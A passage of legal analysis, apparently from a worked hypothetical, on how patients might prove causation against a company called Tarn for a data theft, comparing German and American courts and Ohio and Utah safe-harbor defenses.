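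A German court might find for the patients more easily, because it could infer causation from the lapse, as it could if a defendant had departed from a technical norm. To do so, it would have to extend that approach to the Code, which no standards body wrote.

If the intelligence service was the thief, causation is the patients' main problem. If the service had a 95% chance of success and requiring two approvals would have cut that to 85%, the requirement would have stopped only about 11% of the thefts that would otherwise have succeeded. The AI Office could still find Tarn's Security Goal too modest, even though the patients would recover nothing.

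The ignored warning does not change the percentages, because knowing about a weakness does not affect how well the remedy works. If two approvals would have stopped only 42% of thefts, the patients still cannot prove causation on a strict view. But the warning makes Tarn's carelessness much clearer, and American courts are most willing to relax the proof of causation when carelessness is clear. It also weakens any claim that Tarn reasonably relied on the Code.

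Ohio's defense could protect Tarn on the same facts because, unlike Utah's, it has no exception for ignored threats. The patients' best argument would be that Tarn's security program required it to fix serious findings. If the program required only regular testing, Tarn could say that it had done that testing.
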